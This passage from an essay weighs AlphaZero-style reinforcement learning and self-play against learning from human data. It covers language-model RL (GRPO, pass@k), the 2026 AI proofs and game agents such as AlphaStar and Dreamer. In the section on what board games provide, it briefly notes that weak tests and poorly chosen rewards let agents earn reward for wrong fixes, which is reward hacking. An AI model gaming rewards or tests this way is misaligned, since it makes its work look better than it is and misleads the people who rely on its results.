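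Hassabis compares AlphaEvolve's search through possible programs to AlphaGo's search for the best move, and calls the matrix result its "Move 37 moment". The comparison is fairly loose. AlphaEvolve uses evolutionary search, which alters complete programs and keeps the good ones. It doesn't look ahead through a tree of moves, and it has no value function, since the evaluator can run each program. More importantly, AlphaZero's network learned from every search, while AlphaEvolve's discoveries don't change Gemini's weights, so the language model is no better at the next problem than it was before.

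Even so, the search does matter. Novikov and colleagues repeated two of their tasks with parts of AlphaEvolve switched off. It did worse when the language model had to keep working from the original program instead of the best later versions, and also when they used only a small language model. This supports Hassabis's broad claim that search can take a language model further than it would get alone, but it is little evidence that the search has to work like AlphaZero's.

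### Self-play for language models

AlphaProof still depended on people to supply its problems. Several groups have tried to remove that dependence by having language models learn through self-play, as AlphaZero did.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both set problems and solve them. Each problem is about a short Python program. In some problems, the solver sees the program and has to predict its output for a given input, or find an input that produces a given output. In others, it sees some inputs and outputs and has to write the program. Running the code shows whether the answer is right, and the solver gets a reward of 1 if it is.

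The reward for setting problems is more interesting, because a setter rewarded only for beating the solver would write impossible ones:

setter's reward = 1 − solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds

The setter earns 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right in two attempts out of eight, and nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. As the solver improves, the setter has to find harder problems.

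Zhao and colleagues started with Alibaba's programming model Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. Its average score on a set of coding tests rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. On mathematics tests it rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model had practised only on Python.

In *SPIRAL* (2025), by Bo Liu and colleagues, a language model played both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a two-player betting game with a three-card deck. In each game, one player's gain was the other's loss, as in Go. Training a small Qwen model on Kuhn poker alone improved its results by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. Training it to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger player helped less. Liu and colleagues suggest that habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values carried over from poker to mathematics.

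Sutton told Patel that he saw no transfer anywhere in RL, and these experiments look like counterexamples. But the transfer probably depends on pretraining. AlphaZero would not have improved at algebra no matter how much poker it played. A Qwen model was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, and it reasons about its cards in the same language that it uses for equations. The "zero" in *Absolute Zero* means that RL used no human-made problems, but the model had already learned Python from human code.

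Some of the improvement may not come from the games. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that giving a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards raised its score on a mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. RL had mostly made the model use reasoning it had already learned in pretraining, and random rewards failed to help most models from other companies. The gains in *Absolute Zero* also varied by model. Its method raised the overall average of the Qwen programming model by 10.2 points, but that of a Llama model of similar size by only 3.2. Self-play helps these models, but nobody has shown that it can build up their knowledge from almost nothing, as it did for AlphaZero.

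### Why chatbots seldom use tree search

Tree search added 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero, but the usual way of training a reasoning model leaves it out, partly because it takes so much computation. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before every move in training. A language model that did the same before every token of a 5,000-token answer would run its network about 4 million times. With roughly the same computation, it could write 800 complete answers, and a checker or a vote could then pick one.

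The search could consider whole steps of reasoning instead of tokens, as AlphaProof does with tactics. But ordinary prose has no agreed unit of reasoning and no equivalent of Lean to show what a step has achieved. Training a value function to judge half an argument is also hard, because an error may go unnoticed for several paragraphs and a clumsy start may still lead to the right answer.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1-Zero model learned to reason by RL without worked examples, also tried Monte Carlo tree search. Its *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team gave it up after running into two problems. Text has far more possible continuations than chess, and when the team limited how many the search could explore, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value function was also too hard to train, so the cycle in which better search trains a better network never started.

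Tree search has worked better where a program could check the steps. In *rStar-Math* (2025), Xinyu Guan and colleagues at Microsoft had a small model write Python code alongside each step of a solution, and threw out any step whose code failed to run. After four rounds of search and retraining, the model's score on a standard set of competition problems rose from 58.8% to 90.0%, with search still in use during the test.

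This fits the three conditions that Hassabis gave Manyika for problems that suit guided search: an enormous number of possible solutions, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn which ones are plausible, and a clear objective to maximise. Mathematics in Lean meets all three, but a request for advice about a difficult colleague lacks a clear objective. A developer could train another model to score the advice, but a more thorough search would also be better at finding bad advice that the model scored highly.

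Reasoning models also do some searching in their chain of thought, where they can try an approach, reach a contradiction and try something else. RL makes these habits more common when they lead to right answers, so nobody has to define the steps or build a search tree. This search is less systematic than AlphaZero's, but it can be applied to any problem that the model can write about.

At the 2025 Olympiad, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, reached the gold-medal standard. It solved five of the six problems in ordinary language, within the students' time limit and without Lean. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed Lean, human translators and up to three days. This complicates the case for combining the two approaches, because the more general system did better with less of AlphaZero's machinery.

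Hassabis describes Deep Think's approach as inspired by AlphaGo and counts it as a success for the combination. In March 2026 he wrote that the latest Gemini models reason with some of the techniques that DeepMind pioneered in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but he did not say which ones, or whether they include tree search. If considering several possibilities before answering counts as search, then the leading language models already combine the two approaches. The best support for the stricter version of his claim, that AGI also needs AlphaZero's cycle of planning and learning, comes from formal mathematics.

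## Does human data limit what a system can learn?

Silver and Sutton expect a system that starts from human data to run into the limits of that data. Karpathy and Patel think human data is only a starting point and that reinforcement learning (RL) can then go further. Games allow the cleanest comparison, because researchers can train one program on human play and another without it, then see which one wins.

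### Human examples in Go and StarCraft

Silver and colleagues trained one copy of AlphaGo Zero's network to predict the moves in people's online games and another through self-play. On positions from professional games, the human-trained network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time and the self-taught network 49.0%, yet within a day the self-taught network played better. Training a network to copy people penalizes every departure from human play, including improvements, so the network can get better at predicting human moves without getting better at Go.

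Professionals are right about many moves, though, so getting stronger through self-play didn't always mean playing less like them. The larger AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days, was stronger than the smaller version and matched professionals' moves slightly more often, at 51.3%.

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" warns that expert data "may impose a ceiling on the performance of systems trained in this manner", meaning systems that only copy experts. AlphaGo Master first copied people and then improved through reinforcement learning. It reached 4,858 Elo points, over 1,100 more than the version that beat Lee Sedol, so learning from human examples did not limit it to a human level. Master's start from human games may explain some of AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over it, but the two programs also differed in other ways.

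Work on StarCraft II supports the opposite conclusion. In this video game, players run an economy, build an army and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a ten-minute game takes thousands of actions.

New strategies are hard to discover in such a game. Suppose an agent has learned to fight with ground troops. Aircraft might work better, but the agent would lose more often than before until it had put up the right buildings, produced the aircraft and learned to use them well. An agent experimenting at random is very unlikely to complete all of these steps.

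DeepMind's AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Its average rating was not much higher than the minimum for the players it had copied.

It then improved through RL in a *league* of agents. Ordinary self-play in StarCraft can cycle through strategies that each beat the last, as in rock-paper-scissors. The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, which trained against current and past members and played most often against those they found hardest to beat. Nine other agents, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. An exploiter didn't have to be a good all-round player, because even one trick that worked forced the main agents to learn to stop it. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players.

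Playing anonymously on the game's official servers, AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. Vinyals and colleagues also ran shorter experiments to find out how much the human games had contributed:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
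| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

On this scale, an opponent that does nothing rates 0 and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent rates 418. Without human games, AlphaStar was weaker than the very easy opponent. The human games also helped after the imitation stage. RL after imitation added only 84 points, and keeping the agent close to human strategies while it learned produced larger gains.

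These experiments used one map and one pairing of races, with much less training than the final system had. Human data helped enormously with this amount of training, but the experiments don't show whether a self-taught agent would have caught up with more. The penalty may also have held AlphaStar back by discouraging it from playing in ways that people don't. AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of players, but AlphaGo Zero's lead over people was much clearer.

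Go and StarCraft probably differ because Go rewards small improvements. Slightly better moves win slightly more games, even between beginners, so an agent can improve gradually from random play. In StarCraft, a better strategy may not win more games until the agent has learned most of it. Writing software and running a company look more like StarCraft in this respect.

### How R1-Zero learned to reason

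Language models start from pretraining, much as AlphaStar started from recorded games. For example, DeepSeek took R1-Zero straight from pretraining to RL, using GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem.

GRPO's full formula divides each answer's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

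Suppose the model writes 16 answers and 4 are correct. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

Correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

Wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

These numbers set how strongly training pushes each answer's probability up or down. If only one of the 16 had been correct, its advantage would have been +3.87, so a rare success gets a stronger push than a common one. If all 16 had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a blind spot, because the model learns nothing from the problems that would extend its abilities.

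### Whether RL adds new abilities

GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model has already produced, so some researchers suspected that RL makes a language model more reliable without giving it new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt was right. Researchers call the share of problems solved in k attempts *pass@k*.

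Yue and colleagues compared several base models with RL-trained versions of the same models. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. On a set of hard competition problems, the RL-trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't.

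A base model with hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by guessing. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 school-level problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The base model also assigned the RL-trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers, which suggests that RL had selected among ways of reasoning the base model already had.

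The 2025 paper "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concluded that a model's reasoning abilities after RL "originate from and are bounded by the base model". If so, RL does much less for language models than it did for AlphaZero. Training a small model to imitate a stronger reasoning model, by contrast, increased the range of problems it could solve.

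*ProRL* (2025), by contrast, reported gains beyond the base model after a longer run of RL. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) called the debate over such gains unresolved. Researchers who think the gains are real argue that models need unfamiliar tasks and enough training time to discover new solutions through RL.

### Why the number of attempts matters

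Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. If a model has probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that answers a problem correctly 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92% chance of at least one success in 256 independent attempts. If one success counts as solving the problem, the model will usually solve it, even though any single answer has a 99% chance of being wrong.

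Suppose a model starts at 1% on two problems. RL raises it to 60% on one and lowers it to 0.1% on the other.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average success in one attempt | 1% | 30% |
| Average success in 256 attempts | 92% | 61% |

RL has made the model 30 times as likely to succeed in a single attempt, yet its pass@256 has fallen by a third, because that measure could barely rise on the first problem but could drop a long way on the second. A high pass@256 is still valuable to someone with a proof checker, who can discard 255 failures, but much less valuable to someone who wants legal advice.

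Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) that ordinary RL almost inevitably lowers pass@256. If the model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, its estimated success rate is already high enough to make at least one success in 256 attempts virtually certain. Further practice on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often, making rarer approaches that it might need for other problems less likely. In one experiment, extending training from 5 to 20 passes through the problems raised one-attempt success from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

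A model can also gain new abilities while its average score falls. Chen and colleagues tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable during ordinary RL, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Wrong answers scored −1, so the model could still learn what to avoid. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult tests.

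The standard method still produces the pattern Yue and colleagues found. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised one-attempt success by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. However, experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from how people usually apply RL to language models, and that better methods can avoid it.

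### Getting past problems the model never solves

A model must still succeed at least once before it can learn from pass-or-fail rewards. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), language models learned nothing from such rewards on families of programming problems that they had not solved in a large number of attempts, such as 128. When the training first rewarded partial progress and later required fully correct programs, the models learned procedures that the base model had never carried out successfully. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) overcame the same obstacle by adding easier problems to the training.

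Easier problems can help because hard ones often combine several skills. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so RL has almost nothing to reinforce. If practice on simpler problems raises the success rate on each step to 50%, the model will solve the whole problem about once in 32 attempts, which gives RL enough successes to learn from.

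*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found evidence for this account. After RL, models that already had the component skills could combine them to solve problems that the same models without RL could not solve in hundreds of attempts. Another model had memorised the combined task during supervised training. RL made that model more reliable, but the version without RL matched it when given 32 attempts. Whether RL creates an ability or strengthens an existing one therefore depends partly on what the model learned beforehand.

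Cai and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem to find the limit of what a model could solve. They then had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and trained the model on those solutions before returning to RL. After three rounds, pass@256 had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary RL had lowered it by 0.5. This is weaker evidence about RL alone, because some of the new reasoning came from imitating the teacher, as it did when Yue and colleagues trained a small model on a stronger one's answers.

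These experiments count against a fixed ceiling set by the base model. They don't show that a language model can improve indefinitely by itself, because people had to supply the easier problems, the partial credit or the teacher. AlphaZero needed none of these, since an opponent of its own strength always gave it a problem of about the right difficulty. The experiments were also small. Most of the models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the leading laboratories run RL on a much larger scale.

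Saying that an ability was "already in" the base model also makes sense only if the number of attempts is realistic, which is why Yue and colleagues stopped at around a thousand. A language model gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible text, and they acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. AlphaZero's untrained network likewise gave some probability to every legal move, so in that sense all the games it later played were "already in" a network that knew nothing about chess.

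For long pieces of work, reliability and ability become hard to separate. Take a proof of 199 pages, the length of the paper that accompanied one of OpenAI's results in October 2026, and suppose a model has the same chance of getting each page right:

90% per page: 0.90¹⁹⁹ ≈ 1 in 1.3 billion

99% per page: 0.99¹⁹⁹ ≈ 1 in 7

Real proofs aren't this simple, since a model can go back and correct a mistake. But the calculation shows how RL could enable a model to prove new theorems merely by making each step more reliable.

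### The AI proofs of 2026

The models in these experiments worked on problems whose answers people already knew. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that nobody had solved, which is a more direct test of whether a system built on human data can go beyond that data.

The first famous case was Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought that a carefully spaced grid was essentially the best arrangement, and Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that most experts agreed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grid by a margin that grows as a power of the number of points.

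A system that could only repeat expert opinion would have tried to prove the conjecture true. The result is therefore similar to Move 37, but AlphaGo's designers built it to play Go, while OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no added system for searching through proof strategies. Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails* reports that the model was a large language model trained for reasoning and used no mathematical software. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the company "didn't guide the model in any particular way", and another AI wrote the prompt.

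OpenAI has said less about how it trains its models to reason, but RL clearly plays a large part. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold* reports that the company's 2025 Olympiad model, also a general-purpose language model, drew on recent advances in RL. Jerry Tworek, then at OpenAI, said that the same RL system helped train an agent that operates a computer and a model that came second in a programming contest. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that an internal project from 2023, "RLSlow", first convinced the company it could scale up reasoning. He describes this training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". By this account, pretraining supplied the capability and further training made it usable.

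Science News attributes the proof to perseverance more than creative insight. That may be fair, but AlphaGo also found Move 37 by examining a great many continuations. The proof is still relevant here because Silver and Sutton argue that human data prevents a system from discovering things, whatever method the system uses.

OpenAI's results came faster in the autumn. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and its release of 706 significant results at once a month later. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing open problems since September, and that academics have been rushing to work out how.

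The autumn's results are strong evidence of what AI can discover, but a finished proof alone doesn't show how much pretraining and RL each contributed. The unit distance result is more useful on this question because OpenAI described the kind of model that produced it.

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It concerns where a particular function equals zero, which determines how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given number. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof produced with the company's language model Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times reports that two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day.

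A person played a larger part here than in the unit distance result. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge steered an internal version of Claude towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. For example, according to International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), the argument uses a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

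Mathematicians do not yet know how new the ideas in the proof are. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, known as quasi-Riemann, used many things people had "toyed with" but never put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell whether the proof was a conceptual breakthrough or a clever use of existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the proof, said that mathematicians know it is correct but "don't know what the proof is". In March, Terence Tao had told Patel that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, so if he was right, Claude and Alpöge found one of these.

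Anthropic also combines the two methods to produce these abilities. In Patel's 2025 interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling up RL at Anthropic, said that RL in language models had "finally worked". He thought the evidence was conclusive only in mathematics and competitive programming, where feedback is reliable. The later proofs are in the kind of subject where he would have expected progress.

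The results therefore support both language models and RL. They also refute the claim, which Sutton was still defending in June 2026, that a system built on human data cannot make real discoveries. They are poor evidence that imitation alone is enough, because the systems whose training is known had extensive training in reasoning after pretraining. Those systems had first been trained on a large part of human mathematics, so the results are also poor evidence for learning without human data.

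The 2026 proofs don't contradict Sutton's narrower position, that mathematics is a special case and an agent has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. Human data might also still limit what a system learns in mathematics, because a self-taught system might find a kind of mathematics that no reader of human textbooks would think of. Keating's comment about quasi-Riemann gives this some support, because a proof assembled from familiar ideas is what one would expect from a system that had learned from people. Mathematicians also value *theory building*, which means inventing concepts that explain why a statement is true, and it is unclear whether AI can do this yet.

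### What would settle the question

The most direct test would repeat the AlphaGo Zero comparison in formal mathematics. A laboratory could train one system from random weights and another from human text, with the same computing power and problems, and use Lean to check their proofs. If the self-taught system started more slowly but finished higher, as AlphaGo Zero did, human data would be a limit. If it never found enough proofs to learn from, like the StarCraft agent trained without human games, the limit would matter little in practice because nobody could build a system that avoids it.

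Researchers could also test this by pretraining several models on different amounts of human mathematics, then running RL on the same problems until all of them stop improving. If human data only provides a starting point, the weaker models should eventually catch up. If it sets a ceiling, the models should level off at different scores, in the same ranking as before RL. Most existing studies stop too early to distinguish these outcomes. The experiment would also need problems of suitable difficulty throughout training, or the weakest models would fail because they never earned a reward.

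Mathematics can't show whether human data limits learning in subjects where a system has to collect new evidence. Hassabis's general relativity test is more useful for those subjects. The developers would have to keep every idea from after 1910 out of the training text. They should also let the model request experiments and see the results, because Sutton objects to systems that learn from what people wrote and never get to check it against the world.

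## Can trial and error work outside games?

Reinforcement learning (RL) suited AlphaZero partly because board games are unusually convenient to learn. AlphaZero started with the rules, could determine who had won, always had an opponent of its own strength, and played millions of games in a few hours. Most jobs have none of these advantages. Silver and Sutton think agents can learn from experience anyway, while Karpathy and Patel think they will first need to learn from human text.

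### What board games provide

AlphaZero could look many moves ahead without ever getting the rules wrong. In the real world, an agent has to plan with a world model, and small errors add up. If the model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, a 100-step plan has a 37% chance of going entirely as predicted (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Planning can make this worse, because a search for the plan with the highest predicted reward tends to pick plans whose results the model overestimates. The agent then has to try the plan, see what goes wrong and correct the model, and under Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis it will always have more to correct.

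The real world also has no agreed score. Scoring can go wrong even in software, which should be one of the easier subjects because programs can be tested. Snowflake's *Arctic-SWE* audited three public collections of training tasks and found that nearly a third of the tasks had tests that accepted a wrong fix. An agent that practises on these tasks earns reward for its mistakes. Removing them or strengthening their tests made the trained models more accurate. A manager's decisions have no such tests, and their results may take years to appear and depend on many other people. A designer can still choose something to measure, but a poor choice can lead to reward hacking.

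Success can be very rare, too. A beginner at designing drugs has no equally weak opponent to beat and may fail every time.

Finally, real trials are slow and can be expensive. In *QT-Opt* (2018), Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google had seven robot arms make 580,000 attempts to pick things up. The arms then picked up unfamiliar objects in 96% of attempts, so trial and error worked on a physical task. But AlphaZero needed millions of games, and a crashed car or a failed drug trial costs much more than a dropped toy.

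### How much a result can teach

Information theory puts numbers on the problem of rare success. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, as with a coin toss. If an agent succeeds with probability p, finding out whether an attempt succeeded gives it, on average:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

The most this can be is one bit, when p is 0.5. If the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, it gets:

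0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

A success would give the agent almost 10 bits of information, but nearly every attempt ends in a failure the agent could have predicted. So it needs about 88 attempts to gain one bit.

Self-play avoids this problem. Two equal players each win about half their games of Go, so every result carries close to one bit of information, and the odds stay even as both players improve. But the results of AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go contained at most 21 million bits, or about 2.6 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. AlphaZero learned as much as it did because its search also gave the network improved move probabilities for every position, and computing those probabilities depended on knowing the rules.

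A model learns much more from being shown the right answer, as happens with every token in pretraining, than from trial and error. Dwarkesh Patel compares the two methods for an answer one token long. If the model gave the correct answer probability p, seeing that answer provides −log₂ p bits of information, so a worse model can learn more from it.

| Chance of a right answer | Bits from hearing "right" or "wrong" | Bits from seeing the answer |
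|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00018 | 16.6 |

Patel adds that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing. An agent that starts at 1 in 100,000 therefore spends most of its training at the success rates in the lower rows of the table, where it learns almost nothing from its attempts.

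Real tasks also take far more than one token. Toby Ord works out the consequences in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A language model chooses between 50,000 and 100,000 possible tokens, so seeing the correct one can give it about 16 bits at most. Once the model can use the context to predict what comes next, the figure falls to about 3 bits. A reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens before it finds out whether its answer is right:

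10,000 tokens of human text: 10,000 × 3 = 30,000 bits

One pass-or-fail attempt of 10,000 tokens: at most 1 bit

On software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens, which makes the ratio about 3 million to one. The problem is worse for longer jobs. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that an agent practising on month-long projects would get only one bit of feedback a month.

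### Why reinforcement learning works anyway

RL has improved language models enormously, though it should hardly have improved them if only the number of bits mattered. Ord gives some reasons to be cautious about the calculation. It sets an upper limit on what a model could learn and doesn't measure what it does learn. A task can also award partial credit, which carries more than one bit. And some bits are more useful than others, since details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment are rarely worth learning.

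The AI researcher Beren (2026) develops the last of these points into a fuller reply in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. RL on a language model often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps, which is practically impossible in pretraining. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it feedback on every token, so by the bit count this method should easily beat RL, but it works less well.

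Beren's explanation is that RL supplies few bits, but all of them concern success at the task. Imitation training on a bug fix that names a variable "temp" teaches a model to reproduce the name as well as the fix, and most of the signal goes into details like the name. RL rewards whatever makes fixes more likely. Beren presents this as speculation, and it assumes that the reward measures the right thing, but it fits the evidence better than a simple count of bits.

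But it doesn't help the pure RL position much. Beren accepts that RL gets little information to learn from and can change a model only slightly from its starting point. A model that already writes code needs only a small change to learn to fix bugs, while learning language from nothing takes a very large one. Beren thinks this is why agents that started from scratch needed millions of hours to learn Atari games that a person picks up in minutes.

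Sutton's reply that an agent learns from everything it senses, not just its reward, is stronger here. Patel similarly argues that an entrepreneur whose company fails learns a great deal from the experience, but very little of it from the single fact that the company failed. An agent that predicts what it will see next gets feedback at every moment, as a language model does from text. The information argument is therefore strong against agents that learn only from wins and losses, but weak against those that also learn a world model. However, agents that learn a world model have the drawback Beren sees in pretraining, because most of what a camera records is irrelevant to the task.

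Ord also expects RL to produce deep but narrow skills, since it supplies too little information to teach a model about anything else. Patel suspects that RL often teaches a model to match a type of problem with a way of thinking. A more general habit, such as stepping back to consider the whole project, rarely turns up in the model's attempts, so RL rarely reinforces it. This could explain why models that excel at programming contests still leave obvious bugs in large projects.

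The amount of computing needed for further progress is less certain. Ord estimated in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that the computing used for RL must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times as long. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind this estimate are limited.

### Larger games

Before language models became dominant, several teams tried to make RL more general by training it on more complex games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight over a map that neither side can fully see. A game lasts about 45 minutes and takes the program about 20,000 steps, so a win or loss gives very little information about whether any particular step was good.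 OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards during the game for actions such as collecting gold and killing opponents.

OpenAI Five learned through self-play, without human games. It played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, by 2 games to 0, and it then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. AlphaStar had done very badly at StarCraft without human games, but OpenAI Five is good evidence that self-play can master a long, complicated game without them. People still supplied some knowledge through the smaller rewards and scripts that handled some routine decisions, such as which items to buy. OpenAI also limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes.

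DeepMind tried to train agents with broad abilities in XLand, a three-dimensional world in which a program generates the landscapes and the games. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. A goal might be to put a yellow sphere near a purple pyramid while an opponent tries to prevent it. The training program chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, so that the results stayed informative. After training, the agents made progress on nearly every new task that a person could do, including hide-and-seek, though they often moved objects around until something worked.

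AdA, a successor described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), had to discover hidden rules, such as one that turned two objects into a third when they touched. AdA had several tries at each task and could remember the earlier ones. RL rewarded it for doing well over all the tries, so it learned to experiment first and use the results later. On new tasks it improved about as quickly as human players, within a few minutes and with no change to its weights.

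AdA, which was trained without human examples or a language model, is probably the best evidence that pure RL can produce an agent that learns new things quickly. But its 10⁴⁰ possible tasks all combined the same kinds of objects, rules and movements, which DeepMind's programmers had written. AdA could learn any number of these games about spheres and pyramids without getting closer to understanding things outside them, such as an invoice.

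### Practising inside learned worlds

If people can't program a rich enough world, an agent might learn one. Danijar Hafner and colleagues took this approach with Dreamer, whose third version appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Dreamer acts in a game, learns to predict what will happen next, and practises inside its own predictions. It was the first program to collect a diamond in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human play to copy. Collecting one takes a long chain of steps, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe. Dreamer didn't have to find the whole chain by luck, because it earned a reward for each of 12 milestones and the researchers made blocks break faster than usual.

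Dreamer 4 never played Minecraft during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap trained a world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play. The agent first learned to imitate the players and then improved through RL inside the model. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long attempts and found a diamond in 0.7%. These success rates are low, but a robot that could practise this way could learn with far fewer real accidents. Unlike the other program, Dreamer 4 depended on human data, because it learned both its model of Minecraft and its first skills from recordings of people playing.

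DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, is a more general learned world. It was trained on video and can turn a written description into a scene that a user moves through in real time. The scene stays consistent for only a few minutes, which is long enough to practise crossing a room but not running a shop. The user can also do only a limited range of things, and Genie 3 does poorly at simulating interactions between several independent agents.

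SIMA 2, which DeepMind announced in November 2025, can act in Genie's worlds as well as in commercial video games. It sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 is built on a Gemini language model and first learned from recordings of people playing. In a new world, Gemini suggests tasks and scores the attempts, and SIMA 2 trains on the results without further human examples. It completed about twice as many tasks as the first SIMA but still had trouble with long tasks and remembered little of earlier events. Because a language model produces the scores, they are not grounded rewards in Silver and Sutton's sense.

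| Agent | Where it practised | Human play or demonstrations | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | No | No |
| XLand agents and AdA | Worlds built by DeepMind | No | No |
| Dreamer, third version | Minecraft and its own model of it | No | No |
| Dreamer 4 | A learned model of Minecraft | Yes | No |
| SIMA 2 | Video games and Genie 3's worlds | Yes | Yes |

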